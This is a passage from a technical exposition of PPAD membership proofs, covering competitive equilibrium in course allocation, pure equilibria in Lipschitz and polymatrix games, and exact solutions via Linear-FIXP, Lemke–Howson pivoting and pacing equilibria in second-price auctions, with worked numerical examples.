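F does not fit the 1994 problem as stated. That problem allows displacements of at most 1/n² on a grid with spacing 1/n, but one student too many raises a price by 1/(2N) however fine the grid is. In 2022, Papadimitriou and colleagues called the existing computational versions of Kakutani's theorem "too restrictive to be useful in reductions". Their own version does not cover F either, because it requires image sets that change gradually.

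Selection and interpolation do provide a point p̃ inside a small simplex where the images computed at the corners average to almost exactly p̃. In the two-course market with a grid spacing of 0.01, two neighbouring corners are (1.00, 0.02) and (1.01, 0.02). The computed excess demands there are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel halfway between the corners, so the interpolated map has a fixed point at (1.005, 0.02). But at these prices both students have 0.005 to spare, and F(1.005, 0.02) contains only (1.255, 0.02). A finer grid moves the interpolated map's fixed point closer to (1.01, 0.02) but may not reach it.

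Here we fix this by solving the equations of the two nearby hyperplanes, p₁ + p₂ = 1.03 and p₁ = 1.01, which gives (1.01, 0.02). The same idea works in general, but we have to show that the nearby hyperplanes have a common point and that moving to it does not cross any other hyperplane.

**The nearby hyperplanes meet.** Say that a bundle *misses by r* at given prices if its price differs from the adjusted budget by r. The remainder argument behind the tax lemma shows that bundles which all miss by less than

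γ = g/((M + 1)·M^M)

have linearly independent vectors. We can include the M hyperplanes pⱼ = 0 in this argument. Their vectors also consist of zeros and ones, and their right-hand side, 0, is a multiple of every tax. So at most M hyperplanes of either kind miss by less than γ, and they all share a point.

**No other hyperplane is in the way.** Let h be the spacing of the interpolation grid. If a bundle is affordable at some corners of the simplex and too expensive at others, its cost at p̃ is within kh of the budget. Suppose we want to move onto the hyperplane of every bundle whose cost at p̃ is within r of the budget, for some r ≥ kh. By Cramer's rule, we can do this by changing each price by at most M^M·r. This changes the cost of any bundle by at most M^(M+1)·r, so we could still reach the hyperplane of a bundle whose cost at p̃ differs from the budget by slightly more than r.

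To avoid this, consider the thresholds

kh, R·kh, R²·kh, …, R^(M+1)·kh, with R = 2M^(M+1),

and choose h so small that the last one is below γ. At most M hyperplanes miss by less than γ, but there are M + 1 gaps between consecutive thresholds. So at least one gap contains no misses. Let r be the lower end of that gap. The hyperplanes that miss by more than r then miss by more than R·r, which is at least twice as far as the move can reach.

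We arrive at a point p\* that lies exactly on the relevant hyperplanes. Every other bundle remains affordable or too expensive, as it was at every corner of the simplex. The hyperplanes pⱼ = 0 ensure that no price becomes negative and that free courses stay free.

With different taxes, the extra hyperplanes also prevent the coincidence from the previous section, in which {1,2} and {2} both cost exactly what their students can spend because course 1 is free. In the earlier example with 500 students, the smallest tax already has 28 million binary digits. For 50 courses and bundles of up to five, h needs about 15,000 more. A single node's name in the End-of-Line graph contains 50 prices of this length and takes up roughly 175 megabytes.

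### Weights that clear the market on average

Let students 1 to L be those with at least one hyperplane through p\*, and let wᵢ be the number of such hyperplanes for student i. Let dᵢ⁰ be the bundle that i buys if i can afford all the bundles that cost exactly i's budget at p\*. Let dᵢ¹ be the bundle that i buys if i cannot afford the favourite of these but can afford the next, and so on up to the superscript wᵢ. The other students' demand does not change near p\*. Let sⱼ be the number of seats in course j minus the number they take.

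We need weights aᵢᶠ ≥ 0 such that each student's weights sum to 1 and

ΣᵢΣ_f aᵢᶠ dᵢⱼᶠ = sⱼ for every course j with a positive price,

with ≤ in place of = for free courses. This is a linear program with at most 2M unknowns, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. Othman and colleagues print the condition with an equality for every course, but then the program has no solution if a free course has seats that nobody wants.

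The simplex around p̃ provides weights that nearly satisfy each course's condition. Let aᵢᶠ be the total interpolation weight of the corners where student i buys dᵢᶠ. If the interpolated map moves p̃ by at most η, these weights violate each course's condition by at most 2N(h + η), because the map divides excess demand by 2N.

An exact solution must then exist. The smallest possible violation is the optimum of another linear program, with integer data, coefficients of 0, 1 or −1, and at most 2M + 1 unknowns. By Cramer's rule, this optimum is a fraction with a denominator of at most (2M + 1)!, so it is either 0 or at least 1/(2M + 1)!. If h and η are small enough that 2N(h + η) is below 1/(2M + 1)!, the smallest violation must be 0. Values of h and η this small can still be written with polynomially many digits.

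In the two-course market, let a be the weight with which A gets both courses and b the weight with which B gets course 1. The conditions are a + b = 1 for course 1 and a + (1 − b) = 1 for course 2. Their only solution is a = b = 1/2.

### Fixing one student at a time

In the existence proof, each student at the limit independently draws a bundle with these weights, and the average squared clearing error is at most σM/4. Here σ is the largest squared distance between two bundles. It is at most 2k and at most M, so we can use σ = min{2k, M}.

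Some outcome does at least as well as this average. When there are few outcomes, a computer can try them all. Harvey's *Randomized Algorithms* starts from this case to explain the *method of conditional expectations*, which is useful when there are too many outcomes to try but each one consists of a series of small choices. MIT's *Method of Conditional Probabilities and Expectations* illustrates it by dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that many edges run between the groups. A random division puts half the edges between the groups on average. The method gets at least as many without randomness by placing one vertex at a time, each time choosing the group that gives the higher average over random placements of the remaining vertices.

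For course allocation, we fix one student's bundle at a time and keep the average squared error from rising. This requires a formula for the average after some students already have their bundles. Let μᵢ = Σ_f aᵢᶠdᵢᶠ be student i's average bundle, and let

Vᵢ = Σ_f aᵢᶠ‖dᵢᶠ − μᵢ‖²

be the variance of i's draw. If student i receives the bundle xᵢ, write eᵢ = xᵢ − μᵢ. The total error is the sum of all these deviations.

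Suppose students 1 to i have their bundles. Let S = e₁ + … + eᵢ, and let T be the sum of the deviations still to come. The average of ‖S + T‖² is

‖S‖² + 2⟨S, average of T⟩ + average of ‖T‖².

The middle term is 0 because every future deviation averages to 0. The last term is the sum of the remaining variances, because the draws are independent. So the conditional expectation is

Eᵢ = ‖e₁ + … + eᵢ‖² + Vᵢ₊₁ + … + V_L.

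Expanding the square gives the individual terms ‖eⱼ‖² plus cross terms 2⟨eⱼ, e_h⟩ for each pair of students j < h ≤ i. Let θⱼᶠ be 1 if student j has received dⱼᶠ and 0 otherwise. Then

⟨eⱼ, e_h⟩ = Σ_fΣ_g (θⱼᶠ − aⱼᶠ)(θ_hᵍ − a_hᵍ)⟨dⱼᶠ, d_hᵍ⟩.

The inner product ⟨dⱼᶠ, d_hᵍ⟩ is the number of courses the two bundles have in common.

Before student i gets a bundle, the conditional expectation is Eᵢ₋₁. This is the average of the possible values of Eᵢ, weighted by aᵢᶠ, so at least one choice gives Eᵢ ≤ Eᵢ₋₁. The algorithm computes Eᵢ for every bundle with a positive weight and chooses the bundle with the lowest value. The conditional expectation therefore never rises above its starting value, V₁ + … + V_L, which is at most σM/4. After the last student, nothing is random, so E_L is the actual squared length of the total deviation, and the squared clearing error is at most E_L.

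The algorithm evaluates at most 2M choices. With 50 courses that is 100, compared with up to 2⁵⁰ outcomes in an exhaustive search.

### A case where the choice matters

In the two-course market, the choice makes no difference. A's deviation is (1/2, 1/2) or its negative, and B's is (1/2, −1/2) or its negative. Their inner product is always 0, so the conditional expectation stays at 1. All four outcomes in the table of excess demands have a squared error of 1, which equals the bound for σ = 2 and M = 2.

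No other prices give a smaller error with these spending limits, because none clear the market. If A took both seats, each course would have to cost more than B can spend, and A couldn't afford the pair. If B took only course 2, course 1 would be empty and therefore free, so B would take it instead. If B took only course 1, course 2 would be free, and course 1 would have to cost more than 1.03 to keep A out, which is more than B can spend. If neither bought anything, both courses would be free and both students would want them. The squared error is a whole number, so its minimum is 1.

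Now take three courses with one seat each and three students who want only {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} respectively. Each student can spend 1. The three bundle vectors are linearly independent, and their hyperplanes meet where every course costs 1/2. Slightly different spending limits would only move this point a little. The linear program again gives weights of 1/2. The squared error is 3 if all three students get their bundles, because every course has one student too many, and also 3 if none of them does, because every course has an empty seat. It is 1 in each of the other six outcomes. The average over the eight outcomes is 1.5, which is within the bound of σM/4 = 9/4, but the two outcomes with a squared error of 3 exceed it.

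| Student | Choice | Squared length of the deviations so far | Remaining variance | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2} | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, if student 1 has {1,2} | {1,3} | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2, if student 1 has {1,2} | nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, if student 2 has nothing | {2,3} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, if student 2 has nothing | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

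The algorithm's options tie at the first step. If it gives student 1 the bundle {1,2}, it must give student 2 nothing, because both bundles contain course 1. It can then give student 3 either outcome.

The formula that Othman and colleagues print omits the inner products ⟨dⱼᶠ, d_hᵍ⟩ from the cross terms. Without them, the cross terms always add up to 0, because a student's θ's and a's both sum to 1. Every number in the last column would then be 1.5, and the algorithm could give all three students their bundles, with a squared error of 3. Budish includes the inner products in the corresponding formula of the existence proof, so the omission is probably a slip.

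### Budgets that support the assignment

The last step of the existence proof needs no change. It keeps the prices p\*, gives each student i the final budget bᵢ\* = bᵢ + τ(i, xᵢ), and removes the taxes. Any bundle x′ that the student prefers to xᵢ has a larger tax, so if x′ costs at least its adjusted budget bᵢ + τ(i, x′), it costs more than bᵢ\*. If x′ cost less than its adjusted budget, the student could have bought it at all prices near p\* and would never have demanded xᵢ.

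The input lists only bundles that are better than nothing, but a student who receives nothing also needs a final budget. We can add the empty bundle at the bottom of each student's list and give it a tax like any other bundle. The empty bundle costs 0 at all prices, so it adds no hyperplane.

Suppose that in the two-course market A's starting budget is 1.02, with taxes of 0.01 for the pair of courses and 0.004 for nothing. B's starting budget is 1, with taxes of 0.01 for course 1 and 0.005 for course 2. If A receives nothing and B receives course 2, adding the taxes gives final budgets of 1.024 for A and 1.005 for B. At prices of 1.01 for course 1 and 0.02 for course 2, A can't pay 1.03 for the pair, and B can't pay for course 1 but can pay for course 2.

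### The membership theorem

**Theorem** (Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein). The following problem is in PPAD. Given the courses with their capacities, every student's ordered list of acceptable bundles, numbers β, ε > 0, and a starting budget between 1 and 1 + β for each student, find a (√(σM)/2, β)-CEEI in which each student's final budget is within ε of their starting budget.

Since σ ≤ 2k, the clearing error never exceeds Budish's bound of √(kM/2), and it is smaller when bundles can contain more than half of all courses. With four courses and bundles of three, for example, σ is 4 instead of 6, and the bound falls from √6 ≈ 2.45 to 2.

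The reduction's first function computes the taxes and writes two circuits for End-of-Line. To find the neighbours of a simplex, the circuits compute excess demand at grid prices by going through the students' lists. The second function takes any end of a path and does the following:

1. It recovers the simplex, the approximate fixed point p̃ and the interpolation weights.
2. It finds a gap between thresholds and solves linear equations to get p\*.
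3. It solves the linear program for the students who are exactly at their limits.
4. It fixes these students' bundles one at a time by the method of conditional expectations.
5. It gives each student the final budget bᵢ + τ(i, xᵢ) and removes the taxes.

Each of these steps is deterministic and takes polynomial time. The numbers β and ε affect only the number of bits needed to write the taxes and prices, so the theorem also covers budgets that differ by an exponentially small amount. Solutions are easy to check, as the definition of a total search problem requires. It is enough to confirm that each student's assigned bundle is the first one on their list that they can afford at the final prices and budget, and to count the students in each course.

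Othman and colleagues call this membership proof "much harder than usual". *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* also proves that the problem is PPAD-hard, and *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* cites the combined result as settled. The missing step from p̃ to p\* doesn't put this result in doubt, because the tax lemma's bounds are strong enough to supply that step.

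## Games in which no player matters much: from mixed to pure equilibria

The existence proof for course allocation draws a bundle for each student and shows that some draw has a small clearing error. A similar random step can turn a mixed equilibrium into a *pure* one, in which every player chooses a single action. Critics of mixed equilibria doubt that rational people decide by tossing coins, but many games have no pure equilibrium, not even an approximate one. *Lipschitz Games* (Azrieli and Shmaya, 2011) proves that approximate pure equilibria exist if no player has much influence on any other.

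Suppose all payoffs are between 0 and 1. A game is *λ-Lipschitz* if, when one player switches actions, every other player's payoff changes by at most λ. A *pure ε-equilibrium* is an ε-Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

**Theorem** (Azrieli and Shmaya). Every λ-Lipschitz game with n players, each with at most m actions, has a pure ε-equilibrium for ε = λ√(8n ln(2mn)).

For example, 5,000 trendsetters and 5,000 followers each wear red or blue. A follower's payoff is the share of trendsetters in the same colour, and a trendsetter's payoff is the share of followers in the other colour. When one person changes colour, anyone else's payoff changes by at most 1/5,000, so λ = 0.0002. With n = 10,000 and m = 2, the theorem gives ε ≈ 0.18. For this n and m, the guarantee is informative only if λ is below about 0.0011, since otherwise ε is at least 1 and every profile is an ε-equilibrium.

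A simpler argument works when λ is much smaller. If all players switch at the same time from any profile to their best replies, the other players' switches change each payoff by less than nλ, so nobody can gain more than 2nλ by switching again. In the example this bound is 4, which is too large to be useful. If everyone starts in red, the trendsetters switch to blue, which leaves every follower in the wrong colour.

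### Sampling from a mixed equilibrium

The proof of the theorem starts from a mixed Nash equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem. Each player then independently draws an action from their mixed strategy.

1. **One payoff.** Fix a player i and an action h. The payoff from h depends on the draws of the other n − 1 players, each of which can change it by at most λ. A concentration inequality shows that the payoff differs from its expected value by more than r with probability at most 2e^(−r²/(2(n−1)λ²)). For r = ε/2, this is less than 1/(mn).
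2. **All payoffs.** There are at most mn pairs of a player and an action. The probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the *union bound*), which is less than 1. So some possible draw keeps all the payoffs within ε/2 of their expected values.
3. **No large gain.** In that draw, player i's action pays at most ε/2 less than expected, and any other action pays at most ε/2 more than expected. Player i's action was a best reply to the mixed strategies, so switching gains at most ε.

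In the example's mixed equilibrium, everyone wears red with probability 1/2. A typical draw might put 2,535 trendsetters in red and 2,465 in blue. A follower in blue could then gain 70/5,000 = 0.014 by switching. The theorem's ε is much larger because it has to cover every game with the same n, m and λ.

Using McDiarmid's inequality, a sharper concentration bound, halves ε. Keeping the original inequality and doubling ε reduces the probability of a bad draw to at most 1/(2mn)³, or about 10⁻¹⁴ in the example. Anyone who has the mixed equilibrium can therefore find a pure one by sampling and checking.

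The factor √n is necessary. For large even n, Azrieli and Shmaya construct games with λ at most 60/√n and no pure 1/3-equilibrium. The game can be pictured as a square grid of lights in which each row and each column has a switch that flips all its lights. Row players want the lights in their row on, and column players want theirs off. For some starting patterns, more than a third of the columns have a clear majority of lights either on or off, whatever the row players do. The column players can exploit this at the row players' expense, so some row player would do better by flipping their switch.

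The bound is much better for anonymous games, where only the number of players choosing each action matters. Azrieli and Shmaya show that these games have a pure ε-equilibrium with ε = 2mλ for any number of players. Sampling from a mixed equilibrium is not enough to prove this. In their example, people like a restaurant to be busy but not crowded, and in the mixed equilibrium everyone goes with probability 1/2. A pure approximate equilibrium in which anyone goes needs attendance at the edge of the pleasant range, where going out and staying home give about the same payoff. With 2 million people and λ = 0.01, only about 4% of draws produce such attendance. The result needs both anonymity and small individual influence, which *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* points out are distinct restrictions.

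### Fixing the players one at a time

There is no obvious way to find pure equilibria of Lipschitz games directly. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) contrasts Lipschitz games with potential games, where repeated best replies often reach a pure equilibrium. Goldberg and Katzman (2023), in *PPAD-complete approximate pure Nash equilibria in Lipschitz games*, start from an approximate mixed equilibrium and turn it into an approximate pure one with a deterministic procedure instead of sampling.

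The main setting is *polymatrix games*, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against every other player, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Suppose each player has two actions, 1 and 2. Player i's *discrepancy* dᵢ is the expected payoff from action 2 minus the expected payoff from action 1. When one player changes action, any other player's discrepancy changes by at most 2λ.

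The first step removes bad actions from a mixed equilibrium with error λ/8. If a player's discrepancy exceeds λ√n/2 in absolute value, the player uses the worse action with probability below 1/(4√n). Each such player moves this probability to the better action. Together these moves change any player's discrepancy by at most λ√n/2, so players who still randomise have discrepancies of at most λ√n.

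**Step 2: fix the actions.** The procedure takes the randomising players in turn and gives each a single action. It keeps track of

C = Σ dⱼ²,

where the sum covers every player j whose discrepancy has at some point been no larger than λ√n. The others clearly prefer the action they are playing, and their preference cannot reverse without their first joining the sum.

Suppose player i's probability of action 2 changes by Δ, and let ℓⱼ be the effect on dⱼ per unit of probability. Then C changes by

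2Δ Σ ℓⱼdⱼ + Δ² Σ ℓⱼ².

Choosing action 2 makes Δ positive and choosing action 1 makes it negative, so one of the two choices makes the first term zero or negative. The second term is at most 4λ²n. Over all players, these changes add at most 4λ²n² to C. Each player also contributes at most λ²n when entering the sum, so the final value of C is at most 5λ²n².

**Step 3: correct the worst cases.** At most C/δ² players can have discrepancies larger than δ. Every player who could gain more than δ now switches, all at once. Each switch adds at most 2λ to what anyone else could gain, so nobody can then gain more than δ + 2λC/δ². With δ = λ(20n²)^(1/3), this is less than

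λ(70n²)^(1/3).

For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.0002, C is at most 20 and δ is 0.25. At most 315 players switch, which adds at most 0.13. The final ε is therefore about 0.38, roughly twice the bound from sampling. If each player interacts with at most D others, nD replaces n² in the formula.

In the colour example, all discrepancies are 0 at first. If the first trendsetter is assigned red, every follower's discrepancy in favour of red becomes 0.0002. A second trendsetter in red would double it, while one in blue would bring it back to 0, so the procedure assigns blue. It keeps alternating and ends with 2,500 trendsetters in each colour. Treating the followers the same way gives an exact pure equilibrium. Telling each trendsetter to play a best reply would not achieve this, because both colours are equally good for them while the followers are still randomising.

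When players have more than two actions, a single payoff difference no longer describes a player's incentives. Goldberg and Katzman instead track, for each player, the variance of the payoffs from a set of relevant actions. The set starts with the player's nearly best actions, and another action joins whenever its payoff reaches the set's average payoff. The resulting bound is 6λ(n²m ln(3m))^(1/3).

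### One average or many constraints

Step 2 resembles the method of conditional expectations that Othman and colleagues use for course allocation. In that problem, an outcome whose squared error is no larger than the average is already a solution. But an equilibrium requires every player's possible gain to be small, and a bound on the sum of the squared gains does not ensure this. In the numerical example, C ≤ 20 means that the root-mean-square discrepancy is at most 0.045, but it does not usefully limit any one player's discrepancy. Step 3 repairs the exceptions but raises the bound from order λ√n to order λn^(2/3).

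Goldberg and Katzman leave open whether this loss comes from their method or reflects a real barrier. For polymatrix games, a different quantity avoids it. Let Xᵢₕ be the difference between player i's payoff from action h after the draw and its expected value, and track

Φ = Σᵢₕ E[e^(tXᵢₕ) + e^(−tXᵢₕ)]

for a suitable t > 0. One large deviation makes Φ large, so a bound on Φ limits all the deviations at once.

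A player's payoff in a polymatrix game is a sum of separate contributions from each other player. Each expected exponential is therefore a product with one factor per opponent, which a computer can evaluate to any required accuracy. By Hoeffding's lemma, each factor is at most e^(t²λ²/8), so Φ starts at no more than 2mn·e^(t²nλ²/8). As with the clearing error, the next player has at least one action, played with positive probability, that does not increase Φ. Once every player has an action, no deviation exceeds (ln Φ)/t. With t = √(8 ln(2mn)/n)/λ, this bound is at most λ√(n ln(2mn)/2), and no player can gain more than twice that amount by switching actions.

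| Method | Guaranteed ε | For n = 10,000, m = 2, λ = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous best replies | 2nλ | 4 |
| Azrieli and Shmaya's sampling | λ√(8n ln(2mn)) | 0.18 |
| Sum of squares, two actions | λ(70n²)^(1/3) | 0.38 |
| Sum of exponentials, polymatrix games | λ√(2n ln(2mn)) | 0.09 |

The bound in the last row assumes an exact mixed equilibrium and exact arithmetic. It is half of Azrieli and Shmaya's bound, so the argument still holds with an approximate equilibrium and rounded exponentials. A deterministic procedure therefore works for every polymatrix game their theorem covers.

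### Which games are in PPAD

Only finding the approximate mixed equilibrium requires PPAD. Nash's map uses only expected payoffs, so the earlier proof of membership in PPAD extends to games with many players if a deterministic algorithm can compute these payoffs in polynomial time. The reduction's second function then turns the mixed equilibrium into a pure one. In every game, expected payoffs are linear in any one player's probabilities, so the sum-of-squares procedure also needs only these payoffs, and its bound holds beyond polymatrix games. The sum of exponentials relies on the additive payoffs of polymatrix games.

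As in General-Brouwer, a solution may instead be two profiles that show the input breaks the Lipschitz condition. For polymatrix games, the reduction can check the condition directly from the payoff tables.

Expected payoffs are harder to compute if the input is a circuit that gives payoffs only for pure profiles. With 100 players and two actions each, an expected payoff can be an average over 2¹⁰⁰ profiles. Goldberg and Katzman note that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can approximate such averages for all circuits unless P = RP, where RP is a class of problems with fast randomised algorithms. Random samples give good estimates, so Goldberg and Katzman define a randomised version of PPAD, in which the reduction to End-of-Line may toss coins. They show that this class contains the problem for circuit games with ε of order λ√(n log n).

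### The matching hardness result

Goldberg and Katzman also prove that finding a pure ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for two-action polymatrix games with λ = εn^(−a), for any ε < 0.088 and any a between 1/2 and 1. They replace each player of an ordinary polymatrix game with a population of L copies, who play against the average behaviour of the other populations. Each copy's influence is at most 1/L, and the share of copies choosing an action in a pure equilibrium becomes that action's probability in a mixed equilibrium of the original game. The constant 0.088 comes from *Pure-Circuit* (2022), which proves a hardness result for mixed equilibria.

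Their membership proof establishes that the problem is PPAD-complete for a between 2/3 and 1, and the sum of exponentials extends this result to a between 1/2 and 2/3. For a > 1, simultaneous best replies solve the problem quickly once n is large enough.

Azrieli and Shmaya use the same populations to derive Nash's theorem from their own, which is only about pure strategies. A pure ε-equilibrium among the copies gives a mixed ε-equilibrium of the original game, and letting ε tend to 0 gives an exact one.

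## Exact solutions: piecewise-linear circuits, pivoting and rounding

Most of the membership proofs so far concern approximate equilibria. Finding an exact equilibrium can be in PPAD only if every input has an exact equilibrium made up of rational numbers with polynomially many digits, because a reduction must turn a bit string into a solution in polynomial time.

### Two players and three

Suppose several people see a fire. Each gets a payoff of 1 if anyone calls the fire brigade, and anyone who calls loses 1/2. If everyone stays silent with probability q, a person is indifferent between calling and not calling when the probability that all the others stay silent is 1/2. This gives q = 1/2 with two people, but with three it gives q² = 1/2, so q = 1/√2, which is irrational. The three-person game also has rational equilibria, in which exactly one person calls, but Nash found three-player games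 in which every equilibrium is irrational.

Yannakakis explains the difference between two-player and three-player games. In a two-player game, each player's expected payoff from a strategy is linear in the other player's probabilities. At equilibrium, all strategies a player uses have the same expected payoff, so once we know which strategies the players use, we can find the probabilities by solving linear equations. (A small change to the payoffs removes degenerate cases.) With three players, the equations contain products of two players' probabilities, and their solutions can be irrational.

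Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class *FIXP* for exact problems of this kind. A problem is in FIXP if a polynomial-time algorithm turns each input into a circuit whose fixed points give the solutions. The circuit must compute a continuous map from a polytope to itself, and it may add, subtract, multiply, divide, take maxima and minima, and use rational constants. A fixed point y may be irrational, so the step from y back to a solution must be very simple. Each coordinate of the solution must have the form a·yⱼ + b, with rational a and b. A circuit of this type can compute Nash's map, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for FIXP.

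A computer can only output partial information about an irrational solution, such as its first digits, and even this may be hard to get. Yannakakis reports that estimating the probability with which a player uses a given strategy in some equilibrium of a three-player game is at least as hard as the *square root sum* problem, even if the estimate may be off by any constant below 1/2. That problem asks whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ ≤ k for given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k, and nobody knows whether it is in NP.

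### Circuits without multiplication

*Linear-FIXP* is the part of FIXP in which circuits may multiply only by constants. These are the piecewise-linear circuits from earlier sections.

**Theorem** (Etessami and Yannakakis). Linear-FIXP = PPAD.

To show that Linear-FIXP problems are in PPAD, we take a piecewise-linear circuit F. Its Lipschitz constant has polynomially many digits, so the problem of finding a point x that F moves by at most ε is in PPAD. We can recover an exact fixed point from x as follows.

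1. Evaluate the circuit at x and record which input each maximum or minimum gate selects.
2. Write a linear program with one variable per gate. Each gate contributes a linear equation, and each recorded choice contributes a linear inequality.
3. Minimise the largest difference t between an input of the circuit and the corresponding output.

The point x shows that the minimum is at most ε. The minimum is a fraction whose denominator has polynomially many digits, so it is either 0 or at least a positive bound that we can compute from F in advance. If ε is below that bound, the minimum is 0 and the linear program returns an exact fixed point.

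For the other direction, it is enough to write the equilibria of two-player games as fixed points of a piecewise-linear map, since finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Nash's map doesn't work, because it multiplies and divides probabilities even with two players. But the regularised best response does. If v is the vector of a player's payoffs from each strategy, the map sends the player's probabilities xⱼ to

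max{0, xⱼ + vⱼ/2 − t},

where t makes the results sum to 1. With two players, v is linear in the other player's probabilities. The number t is the largest value of (Sₖ − 1)/k, where Sₖ is the sum of the k largest entries of x + v/2, and a circuit can find these entries by sorting with maxima and minima.

In the earlier game where two friends each choose A or B, this map sends the probability x of choosing A to (11x − 1)/8, cut off at 0 and 1. At the approximate fixed point x = 0.34, neither cut-off applies, so the linear program solves x = (11x − 1)/8 and returns the exact equilibrium x = 1/3.

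### Following a path along a polytope

The oldest method for exact solutions avoids fixed points altogether. A *linear complementarity problem* consists of a square matrix M and a vector q. The task is to find vectors z and s with

Mz + s = q, z ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and zᵢsᵢ = 0 for every i.

The last condition requires at least one entry of each pair (zᵢ, sᵢ) to be 0. In a game, zᵢ can represent how much a player uses a strategy, and sᵢ how far that strategy's payoff falls below the best available. A player can then use only strategies that earn the best payoff.

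Let x₁ and x₂ be the weights that the first friend puts on A and B, and y₁ and y₂ those of the second. The weights need not sum to 1 until the end. The payoffs are 1 if both choose A, 1/2 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, which gives the equations

y₁ + s₁ = 1, y₂/2 + s₂ = 1, x₁ + s₃ = 1, x₂/2 + s₄ = 1.

The pairs are (x₁, s₁), (x₂, s₂), (y₁, s₃) and (y₂, s₄). One solution has all weights equal to 0. It doesn't describe any strategies, but it is a starting point for the *Lemke–Howson algorithm*, which temporarily drops the condition on one pair, here (x₁, s₁):

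1. Raise x₁ from 0. At x₁ = 1, s₃ reaches 0.
2. The partner of s₃ is y₁, which may now be positive. Raise it. At y₁ = 1, s₁ reaches 0.
3. The dropped condition x₁s₁ = 0 holds again, so stop. Both friends choose A.

If we start from this equilibrium and drop the condition on (x₂, s₂) instead, x₂ rises to 2 and then y₂ rises to 2. Both friends now have weights (1, 2), and dividing by their sum gives the mixed equilibrium with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3.

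After every step except the last, exactly one pair has both entries equal to 0, and the only possible moves are to raise one of these two entries. Raising the one that just reached 0 reverses the last step, and raising the other moves forward. The path therefore never branches, and Michael Todd showed in 1976 how to give such paths a direction. These two facts place the problem in PPAD, although the path can be exponentially long.

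Carlton Lemke's more general algorithm also handles vectors q with negative entries, for which z = 0 is not a solution. It adds a variable t ≥ 0 to every right-hand side. If t is large, z = 0 and s = q + t satisfy all the conditions. The algorithm then follows a path that is meant to reach t = 0 but may not.

Two problems with a single pair show that the path can reach a solution or continue forever. For −z + s = −1 + t, lowering t to 1 brings s to 0. Raising z then lowers t further, and the path reaches a solution at t = 0, z = 1. For z + s = −1 + t, s again reaches 0 at t = 1, but raising z now increases t without limit, so the path follows an infinite edge called a *secondary ray*. This problem has no solution at t = 0, since z + s cannot be −1.

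Linear complementarity problems are therefore not total in general, so each membership proof has to rule out secondary rays for its own equations. This became harder as researchers moved from markets with linear utilities to markets with more general utilities and production. Jugal Garg and Vijay Vazirani wrote in 2014 that "proving the lack of secondary rays has become increasingly harder" (quoted in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*). For some traffic problems, the standard algorithm did not apply, and researchers had to invent new pivoting methods.

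Keeping the equations short can also be difficult. Hansen and Lund (2021), in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*, study games played over several moves in which players sometimes make mistakes, but make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. In the ε-version of this equilibrium, an action with a lower payoff than another at the same decision may have at most ε times the other's probability. To enforce this, they restrict the probabilities at each decision to a polytope defined by 2ᵐ − 2 inequalities, where m is the number of actions. With 20 actions, that is over a million inequalities. A reformulation by Michel Goemans needs only on the order of m log m extra variables and constraints.

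For two players, Hansen and Lund then obtain a linear complementarity problem of polynomial size. They treat ε as a symbol, so the computed probabilities are ratios of polynomials in ε, and letting ε tend to 0 gives an exact equilibrium. For three or more players, they prove that approximating such an equilibrium is as hard as approximating any fixed point in FIXP.

### Rounding an approximate equilibrium: budgets in advertising auctions

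Another method computes an approximate equilibrium for a very small ε and then rounds it to an exact one, as in the proof that Linear-FIXP problems are in PPAD. This method is harder to apply when the equilibrium conditions are discontinuous. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (Chen, Kroer and Kumar, 2023) deals with such a case in online advertising.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser who takes part in thousands of these auctions could run out of money early, so platforms use *pacing*: they multiply all of an advertiser's bids by the same number between 0 and 1. Suppose buyer i values good j at vᵢⱼ, has budget Bᵢ and uses the multiplier αᵢ. A *pacing equilibrium* consists of a multiplier for each buyer and a division of each good such that

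1. only the highest bidders for a good receive a share of it,
2. every good with a positive bid is fully allocated,
3. no buyer spends more than their budget, and
4. a buyer with money left over has αᵢ = 1.

Suppose there is one good, which buyer 1 values at 1 and buyer 2 at 4. Buyer 1 has plenty of money and buyer 2 has a budget of 1/4. In equilibrium α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 1/4, so both bid 1. Buyer 2 gets a quarter of the good and pays 1/4, and buyer 1 gets the rest. Buyer 2 would win the whole good if α₂ were slightly higher and nothing if it were slightly lower. Chen and colleagues use a similar example to show that an equilibrium may not exist if tied buyers always share equally.

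To avoid these jumps, they first relax two conditions. Buyers whose bids are within a factor 1 − δ of the highest bid may share the good, and a buyer who leaves more than a fraction γ of their budget unspent needs only αᵢ ≥ 1 − γ. Shares can now change gradually with the multipliers, and Sperner's lemma places the relaxed problem in PPAD. They then round the result so that only buyers who exactly tie for the highest bid share a good, which gives an equilibrium with δ = 0 but γ > 0.

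A linear program can remove the remaining error. Payments are products of shares and prices, which are both variables, so we use the amount of money sᵢⱼ that buyer i spends on good j instead of i's share. Keep the order of the bids for each good, the exact ties and the list of buyers who spend nearly all their budgets. The conditions then become linear:

- for each good, the amounts sᵢⱼ of the winning buyers sum to the second-highest bid, which is αₖvₖⱼ for a known buyer k,
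- each buyer's total spending is at most Bᵢ, and
- each buyer either spends at least Bᵢ − t or has αᵢ ≥ 1 − t, depending on the list.

We minimise t, and for small enough γ the minimum must be 0 by the same argument as before. In the example, an approximate equilibrium might have α₁ = 0.999 and α₂ = 0.24975, with buyer 2 spending 0.2499. The linear program changes these numbers to 1, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing spending by price gives the shares, and a good with a price of 0 goes to its highest bidder.

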